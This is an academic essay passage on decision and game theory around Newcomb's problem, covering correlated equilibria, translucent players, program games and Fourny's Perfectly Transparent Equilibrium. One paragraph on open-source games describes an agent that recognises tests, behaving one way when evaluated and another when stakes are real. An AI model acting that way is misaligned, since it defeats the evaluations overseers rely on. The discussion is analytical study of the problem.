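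Giving Solo and Duo agents different preferences is one way to keep the predictor's record in equilibrium. If Solo agents dislike taking the extra thousand so much that they would pay $2,000 to avoid it, they will rationally take one box, Duo agents will take both, and the predictor will be right 90% of the time about each. But Solo agents then take one box because they dislike taking the extra thousand, so an agent that only wants money has no reason to copy them.

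An AI agent might not know which version it is. But if the game gives Solo and Duo the same information, an ordinary strategy must prescribe the same act for both, so the choice can't reveal the version. If the predictor follows the label, the agent has a 50% chance of a full box whatever it chooses, and expects $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking both. The choice can be evidence of the version only if something about the version influences the choice, such as a difference in weights that the agent can't observe. Standard type spaces exclude such an agent because their players are certain of their own strategies and beliefs. An agent that learns about itself by noticing what it is about to do would have an evidential reason to take one box, though CDT would still recommend both.

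### Correlated equilibrium

Chance can also correlate the players' moves directly. In a correlated equilibrium, chance draws a combination of actions and privately suggests to each player his own action. No player can gain by departing from his suggestion if the others follow theirs. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with the game of chicken, where each player can yield or insist. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one insists, he gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they get nothing.

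Suppose chance draws one of the three outcomes in which someone yields, with equal probability. A player told to insist knows the other was told to yield, so he gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so he expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from insisting. Both players obey and average 5 each, more than any mixture of Nash equilibria can give them both.

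In Newcomb's problem, a suggestion to take one box must have probability zero in any correlated equilibrium, even though chance could suggest one-boxing to the agent and filling the box to the predictor at the same time. Suppose the two suggestions match 90% of the time. An agent told to take one box believes there is a 90% chance that the box is full, so it expects $900,000 from obeying and $901,000 from taking both. It therefore disobeys, and it would do so however strong the correlation was, because obeying costs $1,000 whether or not the box is full. The same holds for any strictly dominated strategy. Aumann notes that no coin toss can get players in the Prisoner's Dilemma to take turns cooperating, because a player told to cooperate would always do better to defect.

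Aumann proved that if players share a common prior and are rational in every state of the world, their play forms a correlated equilibrium. A common prior means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. His model treats each player's own choice as part of the state of the world, so the player seems to learn about the others from his own choice, much as EDT recommends. Aumann replies that the player "is not really conditioning on his choice" but on the information that led to it. When the player considers a different action, that information stays the same, and so do his beliefs about the others.

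Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial. Without it, far more outcomes are possible. Aumann describes a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet each can expect to win 3. Dropping the assumption allows the predictor to be confidently wrong, but it doesn't help the one-boxer, because the argument against obeying the suggestion uses only the agent's own probabilities.

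### Paying the agent for what the predictor believes

The trouble may be that these games connect the predictor's belief to the agent's payoff only through the predictor's move. In a psychological game, a player's payoff can depend directly on someone's beliefs. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced such games in 1989. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) surveys the work that followed, much of it on guilt, reciprocity and concern for one's image.

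Their opening example is a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. If she has *M* dollars, tips *t*, and the driver expects *τ*, her utility is *M* − *t*, minus *θ* times the shortfall if *t* is less than *τ*. When *θ* is above 1, the guilt from each dollar she holds back outweighs the dollar she saves, so she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. The driver takes no action in this game, but the driver's expectation determines her best choice.

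Newcomb's problem fits this form. Let *b* be the predictor's probability that the agent will take one box. The agent receives $1,000,000 × *b*, plus $1,000 if it takes both, so its payoff depends directly on the predictor's belief and the predictor no longer has to fill a box. A player considering a deviation holds the other player's belief fixed, so the agent still gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the value of *b*. Beliefs are also correct in equilibrium, so *b* is zero and the agent gets $1,000. The predictor's belief adds the same amount to both of the agent's options, whereas the driver's expectation changes how much the passenger gains by tipping a little less.

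To get one-boxing, we would have to make the agent feel guilty about disappointing a predictor who expected it. If the guilt outweighs $1,000 when *b* is 1, there is an equilibrium in which the agent takes one box, and another in which the predictor expects the agent to take both and it does. So this version changes the payoffs but doesn't determine what the agent should do.

In some psychological games, beliefs do respond to the choice. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model by the economist Douglas Bernheim in which people differ in how bright they like their clothes but want others to think their tastes are average. If observers see only the clothes, everyone may wear clothes of the same average brightness. If observers will also learn each person's true taste, everyone wears what they like, because their clothes can't change what others will think. A Newcomb predictor that has already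 examined the agent is like the observers who learn the true taste. Its belief may be very accurate, but the agent can't change it by taking one box.

### Types that fix the act

So far, a type has described what an agent knows and believes, and an agent of any type could take one box or two. Types do yield one-boxing if a type is instead a disposition that fixes the act. Game theorists call this a behavioural type: a player who follows a given rule regardless of the payoffs. If we replace Solo and Duo with a program that always takes one box and a program that always takes both, and the predictor identifies the program correctly 90% of the time, the one-boxing program averages $900,000 and the other $101,000. Solo and Duo agents could not make this comparison between rows. Here it is the only comparison left, because the model does not allow a one-boxing program to take both boxes.

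*Decision theory*, an online essay about how agents reason about possible actions and their consequences, uses causal diagrams to describe the difference. One kind of agent considers changing only its action. It treats the probability that the box is full as unchanged, so it takes both boxes. Another kind considers changing its "innards", the physical machinery that turns its inputs into actions. If the predictor examined that machinery, changing it also changes the prediction, so the agent does better with innards that make it take one box.

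The drawback of this approach is that the agent no longer has a choice to make at the boxes. In a type space, an act is rational if no available alternative has a higher expected payoff, but a behavioural type has no alternatives. We can therefore say that the one-boxing program is well designed, but not that it chose well. Whoever selected the program made the choice, and did so before the predictor acted.

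Aumann's treatment of commitment leads to the same conclusion. He argues that if a player can irrevocably commit to a randomised strategy, the model should count that commitment as an action. If we also count choosing a program as an action, the game again begins with a move that the predictor observes with some noise. Such a game can guide a developer, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do once the box is full or empty.

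A deterministic program's type does fix its act, since the code and the input allow only one output. But a program that deliberates has to evaluate options it won't take, and the behavioural type offers no way to do that. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks the usual causal account of decisions has a gap here. In *Dependency Equilibria*, he tries to fill it with "reflective decision" and argues that one-boxing may then be rational on causal grounds.

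### The predictor as a fact about the world

Every model in this section except behavioural types leads back to two-boxing. Stalnaker's view of games in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) explains why. He holds that decisions involving several agents don't call for a special concept of rationality. Other people's acts, like chance events and natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world", and other people's payoffs matter to a player only because they help predict what those people will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this passage to sum up the epistemic approach to games.

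If Stalnaker is right, turning the predictor into a player can't settle Newcomb's problem by itself. The predictor's payoffs and beliefs may help the agent estimate how likely the box is to be full. But the agent then faces the original choice, and CDT and EDT still differ on whether it should revise that estimate for each act it considers.

Stalnaker doesn't deny that one person's choice can be evidence about another's. In a three-player game from Brandenburger and Friedenberg, Charles bets on what Ann and Bob will do. He can bet on whether Ann goes up or down, which pays 3 if he is right, or on a match, which pays 2 if Ann and Bob choose up-left or down-right. Suppose he thinks those two outcomes are equally likely and the others impossible, perhaps because Ann and Bob grew up together. The bet on a match is then worth 2, and a bet on Ann alone is worth 1.5. If he had to treat their choices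 as independent, he would never bet on a match, because when Ann is more likely to go up, with probability *α*, that bet is worth at most 2*α* and a bet on up is worth 3*α*. The same reasoning applies when she is more likely to go down.

Some definitions of rationalizability forbid beliefs like Charles's. Stalnaker thinks the only general motive for forbidding them would be confusing causal with evidential reasoning. Ann's choice can't influence Bob's, but Charles may still learn something about Bob from what Ann chose. A spectator at Newcomb's game can likewise bet that a one-boxer's box is full and expect to win. The usual theorems about dominated strategies assume independence, so under them the spectator can use this correlation but the agent can't.

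A theory that treats other people's acts as facts to have beliefs about should explain where those beliefs come from. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, argue that the standard models don't. They illustrate the problem with a stag hunt, in which two hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 2. A theorist who sees both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares, can construct prior beliefs that make their choices rational, but this doesn't help a hunter who has yet to decide.

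The dispute goes back to 1982, when Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey urged game theorists to look to psychology for an account of prior beliefs. Harsanyi objected that game theory should study how to choose priors rationally, given that the other players are rational too. Aumann responded by assuming common priors and common belief in rationality. Michael Bacharach and Susan Hurley, whom Larrouy and Lecouteux quote, called the lack of an independent account of priors "a grave lacuna".

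The type space for Solo and Duo has the same gap, since the 90% was an input. This is harmless for some predictors. If the predictor reads a label attached during training, the agent can reasonably treat the label as settled. But if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's code, its belief comes from the same reasoning the agent is about to carry out. A type space can record how often the predictor's belief matches the agent's choice, but not why, and the agent holds that belief fixed in both cases.

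Larrouy and Lecouteux propose that people predict one another by simulation. A hunter imagines being in the other hunter's position, works out what she would do with the aims and beliefs she thinks he has, and predicts that he will do the same. Her prediction can be wrong if he reasons differently, for instance if he always picks the option with the best worst case and therefore hunts hares. Larrouy and Lecouteux also conclude that a rational player who forms beliefs this way may expect the other player to behave differently depending on which act she is considering. Stalnaker's models cannot represent such a player. Halpern and Pass point out that his models, like others of that period, keep everyone else's strategy fixed when one player switches.

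## Letting a player expect others to react: translucent players

Two large firms must each decide whether to cooperate or sue the other. Suing brings a firm a small gain *r* whatever the other does, while being sued brings a large penalty *p*. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so in an ordinary game both firms sue. But each firm has to discuss its plan with its board first, and someone may leak it. Halpern and Pass use this example to introduce translucent players, who believe that others might change their strategies if they changed their own.

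Suppose firm 1 intends to cooperate and expects firm 2 to do the same. It thinks that a plan to sue would leak with probability *ε*, and that firm 2 would sue too if it leaked. Cooperating pays 0 and switching to suing pays *r* − *εp* on average, so firm 1 cooperates if *εp* is greater than *r*. If the gain *r* is 1 and the penalty *p* is 20, any leak probability above 5% is enough. If firm 2 reasons the same way, both cooperate.

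An ordinary game leaves out this dependence, in which Bob's whole strategy changes because Ann's did. Here the dependence exists only in the players' beliefs. Firm 1 cooperates because of what it thinks firm 2 would do, whether or not that belief is correct.

### States, switches and beliefs

The model starts with a set of states. Each state specifies all the players' strategies and the probabilities they assign to the states. Players are certain of their own strategies and beliefs, as in a standard type space.

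Halpern and Pass then add a closest-state function, *f*. If player *i* switched to strategy *σ* in state *ω*, the resulting state would be *f*(*ω*, *i*, *σ*). The only restrictions are that the player uses *σ* in the resulting state, and that the state doesn't change if she was already using *σ*. If a switch sets off a chain of reactions, *f* gives the state after they have settled.

The function returns only one state, so any uncertainty about reactions has to be part of the states themselves. If firm 1 thinks a leak has a 10% probability, we need two states in which both firms cooperate.

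| State | Firm 1's probability | What the firms do | What they would do if firm 1 switched to suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.9 | Both cooperate | Firm 1 sues, firm 2 cooperates |
| Leaky | 0.1 | Both cooperate | Both sue |

To find what firm 1 believes would happen if it sued, we move each state's probability to the state that *f* assigns to it. The resulting probabilities are firm 1's counterfactual beliefs, with a 90% chance that it would sue alone and a 10% chance that both firms would sue. With the gain and penalty above, suing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 20) = −1, so cooperating is better.

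A translucent player is rational if her strategy's expected payoff, given her actual beliefs, is at least as high as the expected payoff of each alternative, given her counterfactual beliefs about switching to it. In an ordinary game, she would use her actual beliefs to evaluate the alternatives too.

A player's counterfactual beliefs are what she now thinks would happen if she switched strategies, which may differ from what she would think after switching. Halpern and Pass give the example of a cautious person who considers a reckless strategy and assesses its risks cautiously, although she would be in a reckless frame of mind if she adopted it. On this reading, a player's strategy in a state is what she intends to do, and a switch is a change of intention.

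In Halpern and Pass's model, others' reactions affect a player's choice only through her beliefs about them, so nobody has to announce how they would react. The model therefore avoids the hierarchy in Nigel Howard's 1960s theory of metagames, where players choose rules for responding to others' strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on.

### What rationality still rules out

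If Ann can believe anything about Bob's reactions, she can justify many more strategies. One limit is to require her to believe that Bob would still be rational if she switched strategy. Common counterfactual belief of rationality (CCBR) extends this to every level. It requires that everyone is rational, that everyone believes the others would remain rational even if he or she switched strategy, that everyone believes the others would still believe this, and so on.

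CCBR concerns only the rationality of others. Ann doesn't have to believe that she would be rational after switching, since that could be true only if all her strategies were equally good. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) contrasts CCBR with the stronger assumption that all players are rational in every possible world.

The strategies consistent with CCBR depend on the closest-state function. If one player's switch never changes anyone else's strategy or beliefs, these strategies are exactly the rationalizable ones, as in the standard theory. Ordinary games are therefore a special case of the model.

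If the closest-state function can be anything, CCBR rules out far fewer strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. A player can justify any strategy except these by believing that the others are doing what suits her best, and that they would do whatever hurt her most if she switched. Halpern and Pass prove that the strategies consistent with CCBR are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies, in any order.

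They use a simple game to show how far this removal can go. Two players each announce a whole number from 1 to *k*. Both receive the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Suppose *k* is 4. Announcing 1 always pays 1, while any higher number pays at least 1.5, so 1 is minimax dominated. Once 1 is removed, announcing 2 always pays 2, while any higher number pays at least 2.5. Once 2 is removed, announcing 3 always pays 3, while announcing 4 pays at least 3.5, so only 4 remains. In general, reaching the highest number takes *k* − 1 rounds of removal.

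Under CCBR, a player can't justify announcing 2 by saying that if she announced 4, the other player would punish her by announcing 1. CCBR requires her to think that the other player would react rationally, and announcing 1 is never rational.

The theorem covers only switches to pure strategies. Suppose a safe option yields 1, and each of two gambles yields 4 or 0 depending on what the other players do, with one yielding 4 whenever the other yields 0. Neither gamble minimax dominates the safe option, because either might yield 0. Tossing a coin to choose between the gambles would yield 2 on average whatever the other players did, but the model doesn't include this alternative.

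The next result also assumes that players know one another's strategies, as in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann can choose a safe option that pays 100 or a risky one that pays 150 if Bob goes left and 50 if he goes right. The risky option isn't minimax dominated. But if Ann knows that Bob is going right, the risky option pays her 50, and switching would pay 100 however Bob reacted. So each player must get at least what she could guarantee herself, a condition known as individual rationality. When players know one another's strategies and CCBR holds, the possible outcomes are those that survive the removal of minimax dominated strategies and are individually rational in the game that remains.

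If the players have only common belief in rationality, not CCBR, every individually rational outcome of the original game is possible. In the number game, for example, both players could announce 2, since each gets 2 and can guarantee herself only 1.5. Every individually rational outcome is also possible in program equilibrium, in which people submit programs that read one another's code. In both cases, a player may expect others to punish her even when doing so hurts them too. CCBR allows only punishments that would be rational for whoever carried them out.

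### A translucent agent at the boxes

Suppose again that the predictor gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Taking one box pays $1,000,000 at best, more than the $1,000 that taking both pays at worst. Taking both pays $1,001,000 at best, while taking one pays nothing at worst. So neither act is minimax dominated, and neither is either prediction. CCBR therefore permits all four combinations of choice and prediction.

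Assuming that the players also know each other's strategies excludes only the case in which the agent takes one box knowing it is empty, since the agent could guarantee itself $1,000 by taking both. Oddly, this assumption still allows a predictor to fill the box for an agent it knows will take both. The predictor may believe that if it left the box empty, the agent would take only that box, so its prediction would be wrong either way.

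To get a definite answer, we have to specify the agent's counterfactual beliefs. Suppose the agent intends to take one box and is sure that it is full. It thinks that if it switched to taking both, the predictor would detect the switch with probability *α*, in which case the box would be empty. Keeping to its plan pays $1,000,000. Switching has an expected payoff of $1,000 + (1 − *α*) × $1,000,000, which is lower if *α* is above 0.001. Weber's game has the same threshold, but there it applies to the chance that the predictor can still change the contents.

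The agent might instead intend to take both boxes and be sure that the opaque one is empty. It then expects $1,000, and switching to one-boxing would be better only if there were more than a 0.001 chance that the predictor would detect the switch and fill the box. The model allows the chance of detection to depend on which way the agent switches. An agent that thinks the predictor would notice a switch to two-boxing but not a switch to one-boxing can therefore rationally keep whichever plan it has.

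In this model, the predictor "detects" a switch to two-boxing if it forecast two-boxing in the closest state where the agent takes both boxes. The word suggests that the predictor notices the switch and responds, but the model doesn't require that, and it would be impossible in Newcomb's problem because the prediction is already made. Whether the predictor forecast two-boxing in that closest state depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the switch. Suppose the agent intends to take one box, and the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

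| What the switch leaves unchanged | Chance of a full box after switching to both | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of the box | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| The predictor's accuracy | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The first row is CDT's calculation and the second is EDT's.

CDT and EDT therefore disagree only about this function, and the model doesn't specify it. Halpern and Pass describe a restricted version in which a switch can change a player's beliefs about the others by at most *ε*. When *ε* is zero, this version gives the standard results for ordinary games. One-boxing can be rational in Newcomb's problem only if *ε* is at least 0.001, but the restriction gives no reason to choose one value over another.

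Causal decision theorists already use counterfactuals of this kind. As Dorst explains, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper evaluate an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would occur if the agent did the act. They call a state causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold under one act exactly when it would hold under the other. On their account, the contents of the box are independent of the choice, so the agent should take both boxes. The expected payoff of switching strategies in the translucent model has the same form, with the other players' strategies as the states. Gibbard and Harper can recommend an act because they also specify which counterfactuals are true.

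Someone who draws a causal diagram of the problem must similarly decide whether to alter the agent's action or its "innards", as in the essay *Decision theory*. This decision is especially hard to avoid when the agent is a deterministic program, because the same program can't produce a different output from the same input. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* notes that it isn't obvious how to build a causal diagram in which such an agent's action is a single node.

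Two related theories put the dependence directly into players' probabilities. Spohn's dependency equilibria allow the players' actions to be correlated, and the best such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation. He accepts that this seems to conflict with ordinary ideas about causation, so he develops his account of reflective decision.

The economist Bruno Salcedo independently developed a theory that Halpern and Pass call conjectural rationalizability, in which a player has a separate belief about the others for each action she might take. The rationalizable strategies are again those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies, which Salcedo calls absolutely dominated. Both theories let Ann's probabilities for Bob's action vary with her own action. A causal decision theorist would accept those probabilities as a description of the evidence but would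 not use them to choose.

### Writing the leak into the game

If firm 1 is worried about a leak, it may seem simpler to make the leak a move in a larger game. Firm 2 would sometimes receive a signal of firm 1's plan and could change its own in response. The closest-state function would then follow from the rules of the game.

Halpern and Pass give several reasons for not using this approach. The larger game would have to specify how firms respond to a leak, and how they respond if they hear nothing but suspect that the other side has changed its plan. It would also need probabilities for the signals. A firm's reaction might leak too, and so might the reaction to that, so strategies would have to cover an endless sequence of leaks. It also becomes unclear what it means for a firm to intend to sue if it can still change its mind. For example, it might intend to sue only if it hears nothing.

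Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, takes the explicit approach and asks which beliefs about reactions can arise from the order of moves and what players observe. He assumes no binding agreements, side payments or repeated meetings. In his example, two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma hire a lawyer to schedule their meetings with the prosecutor in a random order. The lawyer advises each prisoner to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, in which case he advises confessing. He tells them nothing else.

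A prisoner advised to stay silent doesn't know whether he is first or second. If he is first and confesses, the other will learn of it and confess too. If he is second, the other has already stayed silent. The two cases are equally likely, so both stay silent if the gain from confessing alone is no larger than the loss when both confess instead of staying silent. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, that gain is $1,000 and the loss is $999,000, so the condition holds easily and both prisoners would leave the $1,000.

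This is an ordinary game in which each prisoner is right to expect a reaction. Only the prisoner who goes second can react, so the two prisoners' chances of provoking a reaction must add up to 100%, while in the translucent model each could be certain of provoking one. Salcedo proves that his mediated games cover every outcome that equilibrium play can produce under his assumptions. If a Newcomb predictor has already made its final move, the agent has no chance of going first, so no arrangement of this kind can justify one-boxing. Salcedo also mentions the criticism that some beliefs in models with unexplained dependence may be inconsistent with free will.

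The objections to an explicit game are weaker for an AI agent whose code someone else can read. If the agent is a fixed program, its code is a complete plan for responding to any information it receives, so there is no separate intention to interpret. If the programs are final before anyone inspects them, there is also no endless sequence of leaks and reactions. The modeler still has to specify what the other side learns, but whoever grants access to the code may know this. The objections return if an agent can rewrite itself after learning about the other, or if nobody knows how much of its code has leaked.

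*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a game for programs with partial knowledge of each other. Each player submits a program. A "transparency map" then gives each program a belief about the other program, based on what the other player actually submitted. This belief can range from exact knowledge of the other program's code to no information about it.

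Transparency makes no difference if both players can make undetectable deviations, meaning that each can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes any action she wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria of the program game then have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In Newcomb's problem, this means the agent takes both boxes and the predictor leaves the opaque one empty.

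Testing the agent only on a set of sample inputs can leave room for such deviations. If the agent can tell a test from the real choice, it can take one box in every test and both boxes when the money is real. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with the concern that AI systems can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

If the predictor instead receives the exact code, there is an equilibrium in which the agent's program takes one box and the predictor's program fills the box only for programs that take one box. Taking both boxes is still an equilibrium too, because every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium at any level of transparency. In this game, the transparency map determines what the predictor would have done if someone had submitted a different program, so it provides a closest-state function for the choice of program, but not for the agent's choice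 once the box has been filled or left empty.

### Translucency and human cooperation

People often cooperate with strangers in experiments, even when they will never meet again and defection is dominant. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, propose that they do so partly because they believe others can see through them. In their model, a player who intends to cooperate thinks each of the others will cooperate with probability *β*. He also thinks that if he switched to defecting, each of them would independently notice with probability *α* and defect in response. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, he expects *βb* − *c* from cooperating and (1 − *α*)*βb* from defecting, so he cooperates if *αβb* is greater than *c*. When *b* is $1,000,000, *c* is $1,000 and *β* is 1, *α* must be greater than 0.001, which is the threshold for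 Newcomb's problem.

Capraro and Halpern apply the same beliefs to four games and compare the results with six patterns from earlier experiments.

| Game | What cooperating means | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit | More cooperation with a larger benefit, less with a higher cost |
| Public Goods game | Putting all one's money into a pot that is multiplied and split evenly | More cooperation with a higher return and with more players |
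| Traveler's Dilemma | Claiming the maximum for damaged luggage, when the lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher one pays a penalty | Less cooperation with a larger bonus and penalty |
| Bertrand competition | Charging the highest price, when the cheapest firm makes all the sales | Less cooperation with more firms and with a higher minimum price |

In the Public Goods game, suppose each player receives half of every dollar anyone contributes. Contributing is then rational for a player with these beliefs if *αβ* is above one third in a group of four, or above one ninth in a group of ten. Cooperation is easier to justify in a larger group because more people might notice a defection and stop contributing.

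In the Traveler's Dilemma, a little translucency can be enough to keep a player from undercutting. Suppose claims can be anything from $2 to $100, the bonus and penalty are $2, and a traveler is 80% sure that the other will claim $100 and otherwise expects a claim of $2. If he assumes the other cannot react to his choice, he expects $80 from claiming $100 and $80.80 from claiming $99, so he undercuts. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the other would notice him undercutting and drop to $2, he expects only $72.72 from claiming $99, so he claims $100. With a bonus and penalty of $50 and the same 10% chance of being noticed, he expects $70.40 from claiming $100 and $93.84 from claiming $99, so he undercuts.

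The prediction that cooperation falls as the number of firms in Bertrand competition rises is less secure. Suppose the highest price is 100. With two firms, undercutting by 1 nearly doubles a firm's sales, so cooperation requires an *α* of at least 0.495. With four firms, it requires only about 0.37, because three others might notice. But with more firms, it is less likely that all of them will keep the price high, which makes cooperation harder to justify. Whether cooperation falls overall depends on how common each combination of *α* and *β* is in the population, and Capraro and Halpern assume only that every combination occurs.

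Some rival theories fit the data less well. In quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones, so it can't predict more than 50% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Experiments have found nearly 80% cooperation when the benefit was ten times the cost. But a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people also care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts all six patterns. So the patterns don't show that translucency is the cause, and Capraro and Halpern expect that several factors contribute.

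There is more direct evidence that people feel translucent. Liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and pictures of watching eyes make people give more in Public Goods games. Translucency could also explain a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice but only 63% did when they didn't. A player who knows the other's choice doesn't have to worry that the other will react. Shafir and Tversky attributed the difference to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their reasoning influenced someone else's while knowing that it doesn't.

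However, nobody had measured *α* itself. Subjects in typical experiments are also anonymous and play over computers, so the other player has nothing to notice. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into a setting where they are "arguably inappropriate". This would explain why people cooperate, but it would not show that they are right to.

Experience might not correct the mistake. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, defines a translucent equilibrium, in which players are right about what others are doing and choose rationally given what they think would happen if they switched. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium. The players' beliefs about how others would react don't have to be accurate, and someone who always cooperates never finds out what would have happened if he had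 defected.

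## Requiring every prediction to be correct

In the translucent model, a player may hold almost any belief about what others would do if she switched strategy. Several theorists have restricted these beliefs by assuming that everyone would predict everyone else correctly, whatever anyone chose. In Newcomb's problem, this means that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, the predictor would have left the opaque one empty.

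### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter proposed an early version of this idea in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. It applies to symmetric games, where all the players have the same options and face the same payoffs. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, every rational player will arrive at it, so they will all make the same choice. "Superrational" players therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and pick the best one. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

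| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so superrational players cooperate. Neither player affects the other, and they make the same choice only because they reason the same way.

Hofstadter posed a 20-player prisoner's dilemma to his colleagues. Fourny (2017) recounts in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* that Gardner compared the game to Newcomb's problem and then defected, "with a sign of regret". But superrationality can't settle Newcomb's problem directly, because the agent and the predictor have different options and payoffs.

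### Dupuy's reading of Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in 1992 that two-boxers are wrong to infer counterfactual independence from causal independence. The contents of the box are causally independent of the choice if the choice has no effect on them, and counterfactually independent if they would have been the same had the agent chosen differently.

Ghislain Fourny, a computer scientist, develops this view in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*. He keeps CDT's method of weighting each payoff by the probability that it would result from the act, but assumes that the prediction would have been correct whichever act the agent chose. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. EDT gives the same figures for an infallible predictor, but Fourny considers his theory different because it uses counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities. He thinks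 Newcomb's problem is underspecified because it leaves open what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

Fourny cites entangled particles as evidence that two events can be causally independent but counterfactually dependent. If the measurement of one particle had come out differently, so would the measurement of the other, though neither affects the other. The analogy is imperfect because the agent chooses how many boxes to take, whereas an experimenter doesn't choose how a measurement comes out.

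### The Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium

Fourny extends superrationality to asymmetric games by making two assumptions. *Necessary rationality* means that all players are rational in every possible world, including worlds where someone chose differently. *Necessary knowledge of strategies* means that all players correctly foresee the outcome in every possible world. He considers only games in which players don't randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

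If everyone foresees the outcome, it must be individually rational, as in the translucent model. We therefore first find each player's guarantee, the highest of her strategies' worst payoffs, and remove every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee. The players know that the removed outcomes can't occur, so we recalculate the guarantees using only the remaining outcomes and repeat the removal. An outcome that survives every round is a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

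In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where someone gets 0. Once those are gone, cooperating guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

Fourny's main asymmetric example has three strategies for each player.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
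| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Ann picks the row, and bottom is her best choice whatever Bob does. Bob's best reply is right, so the only Nash equilibrium has payoffs (5, 6). Fourny's procedure takes two rounds.

| Round | Ann's guarantee | Bob's guarantee | Outcomes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, from bottom | 3, from right | (6, 8), (8, 5), (5, 6) |
| 2 | 6, from top | 8, from left | (6, 8) |

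In the second round, top and left can each lead only to (6, 8), so top guarantees Ann 6 and left guarantees Bob 8. Ann would therefore refuse (5, 6), and Bob would refuse both (5, 6) and (8, 5). The result is (6, 8), as in Fourny's paper, and both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium.

Ann reaches this outcome by playing a strictly dominated strategy. If she switched to bottom and Bob stayed with left, she would get 7. But Bob would then get 0, and he would not have chosen left if he had foreseen that.

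It is harder to say what would have happened if Ann had chosen bottom, because the procedure has removed every outcome in that row. Fourny answers that choosing bottom would show that she was irrational or wasn't acting on what she knew. His formal model uses "impossible possible worlds", where the laws of logic can fail, and he conjectures that his two assumptions can't both hold if the players also reason perfectly in every world. So he justifies Ann's choice by comparing it with alternatives that his theory then rules out as impossible.

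### What the procedure guarantees, and when it fails

Fourny proves that a game without ties has at most one Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. If two or more outcomes remain, at least one player uses different strategies in them. One of her strategies then guarantees her more than she gets in some remaining outcome where she plays another, so the next round removes that outcome. The procedure therefore ends with one outcome or none.

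The equilibrium is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for everyone. Any outcome that was better for everyone would pass every test that the equilibrium passes, so it would be a second equilibrium, and there can be only one. In a symmetric game, all players must make the same choice in equilibrium, because otherwise swapping the players would give a second equilibrium. Since the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, it must be the best outcome in which everyone makes the same choice, which is the superrational one.

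The agreement holds in only one direction, because some games have no Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. In Fourny's version of chicken, two drivers each get 2 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. Superrational drivers swerve. Fourny's procedure, however, eliminates any outcome that gives a driver less than that driver can guarantee. Each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, so the crash is eliminated. Going straight then guarantees 3, and because no outcome gives both drivers that much, the procedure eliminates every remaining outcome and the game has no equilibrium of this kind. Fourny reports testing 12 million three-by-three games, of which about 9 million had one.

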